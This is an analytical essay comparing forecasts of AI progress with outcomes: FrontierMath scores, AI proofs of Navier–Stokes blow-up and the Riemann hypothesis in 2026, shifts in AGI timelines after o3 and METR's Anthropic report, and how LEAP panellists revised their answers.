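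Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original, unpublished problems written by mathematicians. A program can check the answers automatically, and guessing an answer without doing the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of success. A quarter of the problems are at the level of the Olympiad or a strong undergraduate, half need graduate-level knowledge, and a quarter need a specialist. An expert typically takes hours or days to solve one. Epoch AI later added a fourth tier of problems that take weeks or months, but the scores below exclude that tier.

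In the first wave of the LEAP panel, in mid-2025, Murphy and colleagues asked participants to forecast the best score at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. They didn't ask about 2026, so the second row shows the midpoint of the forecasts for 2025 and 2027. The trend column extends the straight line from 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, the latest score participants saw.

| End of | Median expert | Median member of the public | Straight-line trend | Actual best score |
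|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27% | 34% | 40.7% |
| 2026 | 43% (midpoint) | 33% (midpoint) | 56% | 94% by September |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% | 77% | |
| 2030 | 75% | 50% | over 100% | |

Superforecasters gave similar answers to the experts. The experts' forecasts for the end of 2025 were only about ten points too low, but the score then more than doubled in under nine months. The median expert gave only a one in four chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030. Todd, who was on the panel, recalls forecasting 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The panel had no question about 2026, so the first figure was probably his forecast for the end of 2025.

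The experts expected progress to slow. Their forecasts rise by about one point a month after 2025, compared with 1.8 points a month over the previous year. Some wrote that the fastest progress was already over. Others doubted that language models could be creative enough, that suitable training data existed, or that AI companies cared about mathematics. The more optimistic panellists pointed to how quickly scores had risen on older tests such as MATH.

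One panellist observed that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the top. On such a curve, the odds (correct answers divided by wrong ones) grow by the same factor each year. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, so the odds rose 34-fold in a year, from 0.02 to 0.69. Eight more months at that rate would multiply the odds by about ten, to 7.1, or a score of 88%. Todd thinks he made a related mistake in early 2025, when he treated a rise from 10% to 12% as equivalent to one from 2% to 4%. A rise from 10% to 20% would have been closer.

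However, this method would have forecast poorly from the data available in mid-2025. The odds had grown 22-fold between June 2024 and April 2025, and continuing that curve gives a score of 77% at the end of 2025, almost twice the actual one. The straight line predicted the end-of-2025 score much better, although it did much worse over the next period.

Other groups anticipated the progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers an open survey from around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, less than a percentage point from the result. In July 2025, traders in a small Manifold market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, put a 57% chance on this happening by the end of 2026. Both groups chose to take part, presumably because they followed AI benchmarks closely, whereas LEAP's experts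 came from a wider range of fields. But LEAP's computer scientists and industry staff gave forecasts similar to those of its other experts, so general expertise in AI doesn't seem to have been enough to forecast accurately.

### When would AI solve a famous problem?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered a million dollars for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one of these Millennium Prize Problems.

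Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2050, and those surveyed in December 2024 expected it in about 2054. The expected date may have moved later, although the two figures may come from different ways of combining the answers.

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, a few weeks after Olympiad gold, LEAP asked its members whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the other groups gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 30% or less for 2040 and another quarter giving 81% or more.

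These medians are close to what the history of the prize would suggest with no help from AI. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is

1 − e^(−0.04t)

which gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. Up to 2030, the median expert's forecast was about what one would get by assuming that the problems would keep falling at the old rate and that AI would help with each. One solved problem is very weak evidence for a rate, and few panellists can have calculated in exactly this way, but many of the less optimistic ones did cite the prize's history.

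The wording also lowered some forecasts. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Many panellists assumed that their question depended on the award, which made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible whatever AI could do. The two-year wait can explain little of the forecast for 2040.

### Why experts expected a long wait between tests and discoveries

LEAP's experts expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. If their probability of a solved Millennium Prize Problem rises steadily between 2030 and 2040, it reaches 50% in mid-2038. This implies a gap of more than seven years between the two achievements, but the actual gap was less than nine months.

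There were good reasons to expect a gap between solving Olympiad problems and solving famous open ones. Whoever writes a test problem already knows the answer, so known methods must be enough to reach it, whereas a Millennium Prize Problem may need concepts that nobody has invented yet. One mathematician on the panel wrote that AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute had said AI was "very far away" from making any serious contribution to the prize problems.

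Research results at the time supported this view. In 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Gómez-Serrano said an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results after some months of work.

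AI companies improve a model's reasoning by rewarding it for correct answers, which requires problems whose answers somebody can check. One panellist doubted that this training could take a model beyond the human experts who supply the problems. However, a proof can be checked even if nobody knew it beforehand. Software called Lean, for instance, verifies that each step of a formally written proof follows from the previous ones. Optimists on the panel gave this as a reason to expect faster progress in mathematics than in other fields.

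Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, but he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, less than the median expert did. He explains that he, too, had expected a larger difference between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights.

A few people predicted a solution much sooner. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and that the world would see the solution in "a year or year and a half". Many of LEAP's more optimistic members cited this remark, while others dismissed it as corporate talk. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also predicted the advance in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.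 Within LEAP, the most optimistic tenth of the experts gave at least a 44.5% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

### Two solutions in eleven weeks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and weather forecasters rely on them. Mathematicians had not known whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that it can. In the solution, a smooth outside force pushes a fluid at rest into a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as its speed grows without limit, though the total energy stays finite. The official statement of the prize problem allows such a force. OpenAI published the proof both as readable text and in Lean, a formal proof language.

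OpenAI had started training the model only on 28 August. On 1 September, its staff set it to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, partly because of a rumour that somebody had already solved two of them. The rumour actually came from work by the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster on a related set of fluid equations. OpenAI's agents (copies of the model working on their own with tools) solved another version of that related problem first, so the staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents running at once found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents had started. Writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

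This account shows two weaknesses in the case for a long wait. The length of the wait depended on how hard the easiest of the six remaining problems would be for AI, because OpenAI could try them all and concentrate on the most promising. It also depended on how much a company would spend on the attempt, as with AlphaGo. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) on the way to the solution.

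The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, of Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it, along with a more general version. He had guided the early stages, and credited Claude with the decisive ideas near the end. They released the proof only in Lean, in 175,187 files totalling about 17 million lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Rubinstein (2026) describes checking all the files in several ways, including with a second, independently written proof checker. He finished the day after the announcement and found no errors.

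The forecasts of all three achievements can now be compared.

| Forecasters and date | Milestone | Forecast | Reached | Milestone error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd, November 2021 | Olympiad gold | 2039 | July 2025 | about +14 years |
| Metaculus crowd, October 2024 | Olympiad gold | July 2026 | July 2025 | +1 year |
| LEAP experts, mid-2025 | 55% on FrontierMath | end of 2027 | January to September 2026 | +1 to 2 years |
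| LEAP experts, mid-2025 | 75% on FrontierMath | end of 2030 | January to September 2026 | +4 to 5 years |
| AI researchers (ESPAI), December 2024 | A famous open problem | about 2054 | September 2026 | about +28 years |
| LEAP experts, August to September 2025 | A Millennium Prize Problem | about mid-2038 | September 2026 | about +12 years |

The two forecast errors for Olympiad gold are upper limits because the Metaculus question was about an open-source program. Hassabis's forecast, which expired in July 2026, was about two months too early. A different company found the solution.

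Long-range forecasts can be wrong by more years than short-range ones, so it is fairer to compare the ratio of expected to actual wait. In 2021 the Metaculus crowd expected the wait for Olympiad gold to be almost five times as long as it was. For a Millennium Prize Problem, the LEAP experts expected a wait about 13 times as long as the actual one, and the AI researchers about 17 times. By this measure, the famous problems surprised forecasters more than the medal did.

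Experts may still have learned something from the Olympiad gold medal. LEAP's forecast of 2038, made after the medal, is 16 years earlier than ESPAI's, made before it. But LEAP also counted problems that AI only helped to solve, and it surveyed different people. Either of these could account for much of the gap.

### What mathematicians expected during 2026

At the start of 2026, the essay *Forward looking* predicted that by the end of the year AI would write research-level proofs better than the median professional mathematician. For several months there was little sign of progress on that scale. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, 118 forecasters gave a 29% chance that AI would have solved two of a list of unsolved problems by 1 May, and an 8% chance that it would have solved more. AI had solved at most one by then, so anyone relying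 on this list would have had no warning of what happened in September.

In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis that had failed, "as you might have expected". The hypothesis says that, apart from some trivial exceptions, all the points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. Claude did raise the share of these points known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, a large advance on a problem where progress had been slow. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may well have been true, since Alpöge's own timeline of the proof begins in October, but the solution came only three months after the article.

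Two days after OpenAI's announcement in September, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics. The society was already asking who should get credit for such work and whether all mathematicians would have access to the tools. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

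Even so, the Riemann proof shocked many. The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes mathematicians as both excited and resigned. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge, the audience barely fit in the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

No survey asked mathematicians to predict dates both before and after these results, so we don't know how quickly they changed their predictions. The clearest change is that they took a claim more seriously before anyone had checked it. Alpöge had written that he believed he had a proof. On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, cautioned that experts still had to examine it, but thought the word "believe" left less room for doubt than it would have even a few years earlier.

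## OpenAI's o3 and the swings in AGI forecasts from 2024 to 2026

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey collecting forecasts of AI progress by the end of 2025. While the survey was open, on 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with scores far above the existing records on some of the benchmarks in the questionnaire. The respondents followed AI closely and adjusted their forecasts quickly, so the question is whether they adjusted too much.

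### A survey that was open when o3 appeared

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) recruited 421 respondents for *AI 2025 Forecasts* through Twitter, a mailing list and their own contacts. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. That date is less extreme than it looks beside ESPAI's 2047, because the questionnaire's definition covered only cognitive tasks, but the respondents were clearly not typical AI researchers.

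The announcement changed forecasts most on FrontierMath, where o3 scored about 24% and the previous record was 2%. That score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who responded before the announcement. The eventual result was 40.7%, and Epoch AI puts the median before o3 around 30% below that and the median afterwards around 10% above it. These figures must be percentage points, because a median 30% lower in relative terms would have been about 28%, which is higher than o3's score. The medians were therefore roughly 11% and 51%.

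Respondents who answered after the o3 announcement added o3's gain to the old forecast and also expected faster progress from there. Earlier respondents had expected the record to rise about nine points over the following year, while later ones expected about 27. It rose by 17, a little less than double the earlier forecast.

Some of that excess came from OpenAI's figures. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, and o3's best score in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, OpenAI reported 71.7%, but it had taken the best of five attempts. The survey question allowed only one attempt, and the best eligible score that December was 62%.

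A more basic weakness of the comparison is that each person answered only once, so people who answered in January may have been more optimistic all along. Well-known forecasters such as Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford shared their own answers, which probably brought in some of their followers, and people excited by o3 may have been more likely to take part. The organisers also updated the reference scores in the questionnaire several weeks after it opened, so late respondents saw different information. These problems cannot explain the whole change on FrontierMath, since anyone who believed OpenAI's figure had to forecast at least 24%, but because of them nobody knows how much a typical respondent would have revised their forecast.

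### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

| Question | Record given to respondents | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
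| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because of luck. It combined early forecasts that were about 30 points too low with late ones that were about 10 points too high. If the survey had closed a week before Christmas or opened a week after it, the median would have been clearly wrong.

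RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. The forecast appears very accurate, though the result comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and newer, untested models might have done better. On Cybench the median forecast was 20 points too low. The organisers had told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for an earlier OpenAI model. Some respondents also expected companies not to disclose high hacking scores. For OSWorld, Epoch AI first gave a result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which made a small underestimate larger. The benchmark's maintainers had changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after are not strictly comparable.

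The largest error was on revenue, which grew almost fivefold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple. The starting figure was partly out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would give only $19.2 billion.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, close to the expected 80%. For revenue, only 58% did. Hypermind's forecasters had done far worse on benchmarks in 2021, when both language-model results fell outside their 90% ranges.

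People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts but were no more accurate. They did slightly worse, by a margin that chance could easily produce. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because one thinks the tests leave out most of what matters. So this group's good record on benchmarks is little help in deciding whose AGI date to believe.

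### Later during 2025

The longest public record of forecasts for when AGI will arrive is on Metaculus, where Barnett (2020) asked *When will the first general AI system be devised*. To count, a system must meet four conditions, one of which involves robotics. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours calls this definition both too strict and too loose in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. A system that could do most office work might fail for lack of robotic skill, while another might pass without being able to carry out a long project.

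It is hard to show that o3 moved AGI forecasts earlier. The forecasters' mean had dropped from 50 years away to five over four years, but most of that drop came before o3. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his forecast later. In the summer of 2024, the project began writing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that these dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. OpenAI then announced o3, but by the time the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved back to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

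The Metaculus dates then moved later too. An undated copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), probably from early 2025, gives a median of April 2030. By mid-October the median was October 2033. 80,000 Hours reports a smaller change of two years between early 2025 and February 2026, which implies a starting point of about 2031. The forecast therefore moved by two to three and a half years.

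The passing of time can explain only part of that shift. If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, the median would have moved about eight months later between early 2025 and October, but it moved by as much as 42 months.

A second Metaculus question (Anthony, 2020) asks about a "weakly general" system and has no robotics condition. Its median was December 2026 around the time of the o3 announcement, May 2027 by about July 2025, and April 2028 by March 2026. The expected wait was about two years at both the start and end of those fifteen months, as if nothing relevant had happened in between, so the later dates don't show growing pessimism. Forecasts for the harder question did become more pessimistic, with the expected wait rising from about five years to eight.

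The AI Futures Project had concrete evidence for changing its own forecast. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. The project also wrote that its timelines had lengthened during the year.

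The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. The project first combined predictions within each category and then combined the categories. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The project's members preferred the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than what AI could do with it. The original scenario also had an error in its graph of "time horizon", the length of software task (measured by how long a human expert needs) that AI can complete at a given success rate. Progress had been at 66% of the speed predicted by the original graph, but at 104% of the speed predicted by the corrected version.

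A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the average hid the most important failure, because AI had sped up research only 17% as much as the scenario predicted. Such averages can make a forecast look roughly right when its central claim is still unproven.

### Earlier again in 2026

The project's members mostly forecast three milestones. An "Automated Coder" exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists when the company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The table shows the median forecasts for the Automated Coder next to the Metaculus date for general AI.

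| Date of forecast | Metaculus | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | | |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | | |
| Around January 2026 | 2033 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | | |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in April. New models had continued a fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months each, so roughly a third of his total revision came from his impression of a single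 model rather than from the trend.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their grade for the scenario's speed to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They described their timelines as only slightly shorter. They felt somewhat more confident, partly because three ways of estimating the Automated Coder date had given similar answers, but they lost that confidence less than three months later.

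### METR's estimate and the move to 2027

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It looked at internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

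The main measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks on one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

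Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

Five days later, the AI Futures Project responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That fits METR's figures if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation gives only 1.3 when it starts from the 1.4 for all developers. The project judged that a speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August it had still thought that actual progress was behind the scenario.

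All the members now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their estimates of the chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2028. Lifland had given even the easier Automated Coder only a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030.

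Other people's forecasts moved in the same direction within two weeks. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects several revised forecasts, including one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030. By early December, the median AGI forecast on Metaculus was 15 April 2030, almost the same as in early 2025. The question page lists the AI Futures Project's post as one of the main reasons to expect AGI sooner, so the two forecasts are not independent. It is unclear how much of the change in the Metaculus forecast came after METR's report, because 2026 had brought plenty of other news.

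### What forecasters had thought of such an acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a small pilot study that asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The study measured progress by "effective compute". If a new model matches what an old training method could have achieved with ten times the computing power, effective compute has grown tenfold, whether the gain came from more hardware or from better methods. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

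The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When the organisers asked them to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating humans at the day-long problems in RE-Bench, since many of them expected that by 2027 anyway.

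METR's later estimate neither confirms nor refutes these forecasts. METR found a doubling, not a tripling, at one company over one year, and it measured benchmark scores instead of effective compute. Any two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by the start of 2027, so progress would need to accelerate further soon. The pilot is too small to represent anyone but its 18 participants, and METR warns that some of the medians are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

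Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Project's August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. If METR is right, forecasters with some of the earliest AGI dates in the field still badly underestimated one of the quantities they watched most closely.

### Overreaction or sound revision?

Honest forecasts shouldn't drift in a foreseeable direction. Dates that move earlier, then later, then earlier again may look indecisive, but they are in one way more reassuring than dates that move steadily in one direction. The reversals are suspicious only if forecasters regularly undo part of each large change.

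Another sign of overreaction is too much movement. If a forecaster's probability p for a fixed event follows the no-drift rule, then on average

sum of (changes in p)² = fall in p(1 − p)

where p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the forecaster still is. For example, a forecaster at 50% hears news that will take her to either 33% or 67%, with equal chances. Her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.221, and the difference of 0.029 is the square of her 17-point move. Sound news makes people move and also leaves them less unsure.

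On Metaculus, the probability of general AI by April 2030 was about 50% in early 2025, about 33% in late October 2025, and 50% again in December 2026. The October figure is an interpolation between a 25% chance by October 2028 and a 50% chance by June 2033. The two moves add about 0.058 to the left side of the equation, while the uncertainty has not fallen. This is only weak evidence of overreaction, because the equation holds on average over many questions, and a sensible crowd can easily receive bad news one year and good news the next.

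The evidence from 2025 was mixed. Models made slower progress on SWE-bench Verified than the AI Digest respondents or the AI Futures Project had expected, and a METR experiment found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. Meanwhile, FrontierMath scores rose about as expected, and revenue grew much faster than expected. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which curves best predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed the change to reasoning models such as o3. If that is right, the people who raised their forecasts in December 2024 had noticed a real acceleration, and part of the later retreat was an overreaction to disappointing results.

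The case against the November revisions is stronger. Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, concludes in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that "people are updating too quickly". METR studied how fast AI is automating AI research. Many people who expect AGI to arrive late already accept that AI could automate this research. They doubt only that this would lead to AI that surpasses experts in every other field, where data may be much harder to collect, and METR's report contains no evidence about that. Tadepalli also thinks that Anthropic's growing supply of computing power for experiments, as opposed to training, explains part of the acceleration.

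Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a similar distinction but is less sceptical. He substantially revises his forecast of when AI will fully automate AI research, but only moderately revises his forecast of whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. This seems the better way to use the report, because he changes each forecast only as much as the evidence supports.

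The 4% raises a further difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR had a 90% chance of reporting a speed-up this large if it was real, and a 15% chance if it was not. Someone who began at 4% should then end at

(0.04 × 0.9) / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.15) = 20%

and still think that the estimate was probably wrong. To accept it, the project had to conclude that its own model had been unreliable. It did so openly and listed possible faults, but it reached no firm explanation. It also went on using the model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's figures, and these gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of them also rely on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is less impressive than it appears.

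New measurements could settle much of this. If the index for all developers begins to rise at twice its old rate, METR's result was not specific to one company or to the way it tunes its models. If Anthropic's pace slows again when its supply of computing power for experiments stops growing, Tadepalli's explanation becomes more likely. The forecasts for 2027 can be checked within thirteen months. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, and without good measurements, forecasters will have to rely more on their impressions of the latest model.

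## The same experts asked twice, in 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show how much they changed their minds. Respondents to AI Digest's survey answered only once, and ESPAI recruits new people for every round, so neither can show this. In spring 2026, LEAP for the first time repeated a question from its first wave.

Asking the same people again rules out a change in who answers, and it also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose 200 experts rate something on a ten-point scale, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1. If a separate group of 200 gives the second set of ratings, the standard error of the change (the typical size of a difference due to chance) is

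√(2 / 200) = 0.10

If the same 200 people answer twice, and their two answers have a correlation of 0.6, much of the variation between people cancels out:

√(2 × (1 − 0.6) / 200) = 0.06

A rise of 0.20 would be borderline evidence of a real change in the first case and strong evidence in the second. A panel also shows how many people moved in each direction, while separate surveys show only the net change.

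### Who is on the panel

LEAP is due to run for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Its experts in the second wave, in August and September 2025, included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. Fewer than half of these 277 people worked in computer science or industry, so LEAP's "experts" are a much broader group than the machine-learning researchers in ESPAI.

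Panellists earn more for accurate forecasts, but LEAP is due to end long before 2040, so they had little financial reason to be careful on the repeated question. Some members had also dropped out or skipped a survey. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times are about two-thirds of the original membership, assuming the first wave had about as many superforecasters as the second, which had 58.

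### One question, nine months apart

The repeated question is about how important AI will be to society by 2040. Panellists give a probability for each level of the Technological Richter Scale, the forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these average levels for people who answered both times:

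| Group | June–August 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The average expert's change was equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. This is a bigger change than it may sound because, judging by their names, each level is about ten times rarer than the one below. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, closing roughly half of their original gap with the experts.

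The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from level 7 to level 8.

Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than that, and 11% fell by more. The large falls are hard to explain as a response to events, since little happened in those months to suggest that AI would matter a whole level less. Many of these people had probably forgotten their first answer or interpreted the levels differently the second time. If forgetting and reinterpretation caused as many large rises as large falls, only about 4% of participants raised their answer by more than one level for a better reason.

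Random changes like these mostly cancel out in an average. With about 200 experts and changes this scattered, the standard error is around 0.06, so the rise of 0.20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

### How large a change was warranted?

AI had improved a great deal by the second survey. Two companies' systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad while the first survey was still under way. FrontierMath scores had risen faster than the median expert expected. Anthropic had also held back a model called Mythos, and some panellists later interpreted that decision as a sign that AI had become dangerous.

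Software tasks showed the change most clearly. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task a model is expected to complete four times out of five. The record was 25 minutes in August 2025 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*) and an hour and a half when the second survey opened on 20 April 2026. METR had previously estimated that horizons doubled every seven months (*METR Time Horizons*). At that rate, the record would have reached only about an hour by April 2026. In March 2026, *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* argued that recent developments had "dramatically changed the timeline" for AI's major risks and effects on society.

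The no-drift rule gives a rough idea of how much a sensible forecaster should change their forecast. For a quantity such as the level AI will reach, the average squared change in the forecast should equal the fall in the forecaster's variance (the standard deviation squared). The experts' combined forecast in 2026 had a standard deviation of about 1.1 levels. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement between people, so a typical expert's own standard deviation is about 0.8 levels.

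Nine months is about 5% of the time from summer 2025 to the end of 2040. If the uncertainty shrinks at a steady rate, the typical change over nine months should be

√(0.05 × 0.8²) ≈ 0.18

The experts' average moved by almost exactly this much, as if AI had been about as surprising over these nine months as usual. The superforecasters moved about twice as much. Since measurable progress was faster than the panel had expected, the experts' revision looks somewhat small. But the estimate is crude, and most of what panellists will learn about 2040 may come much later.

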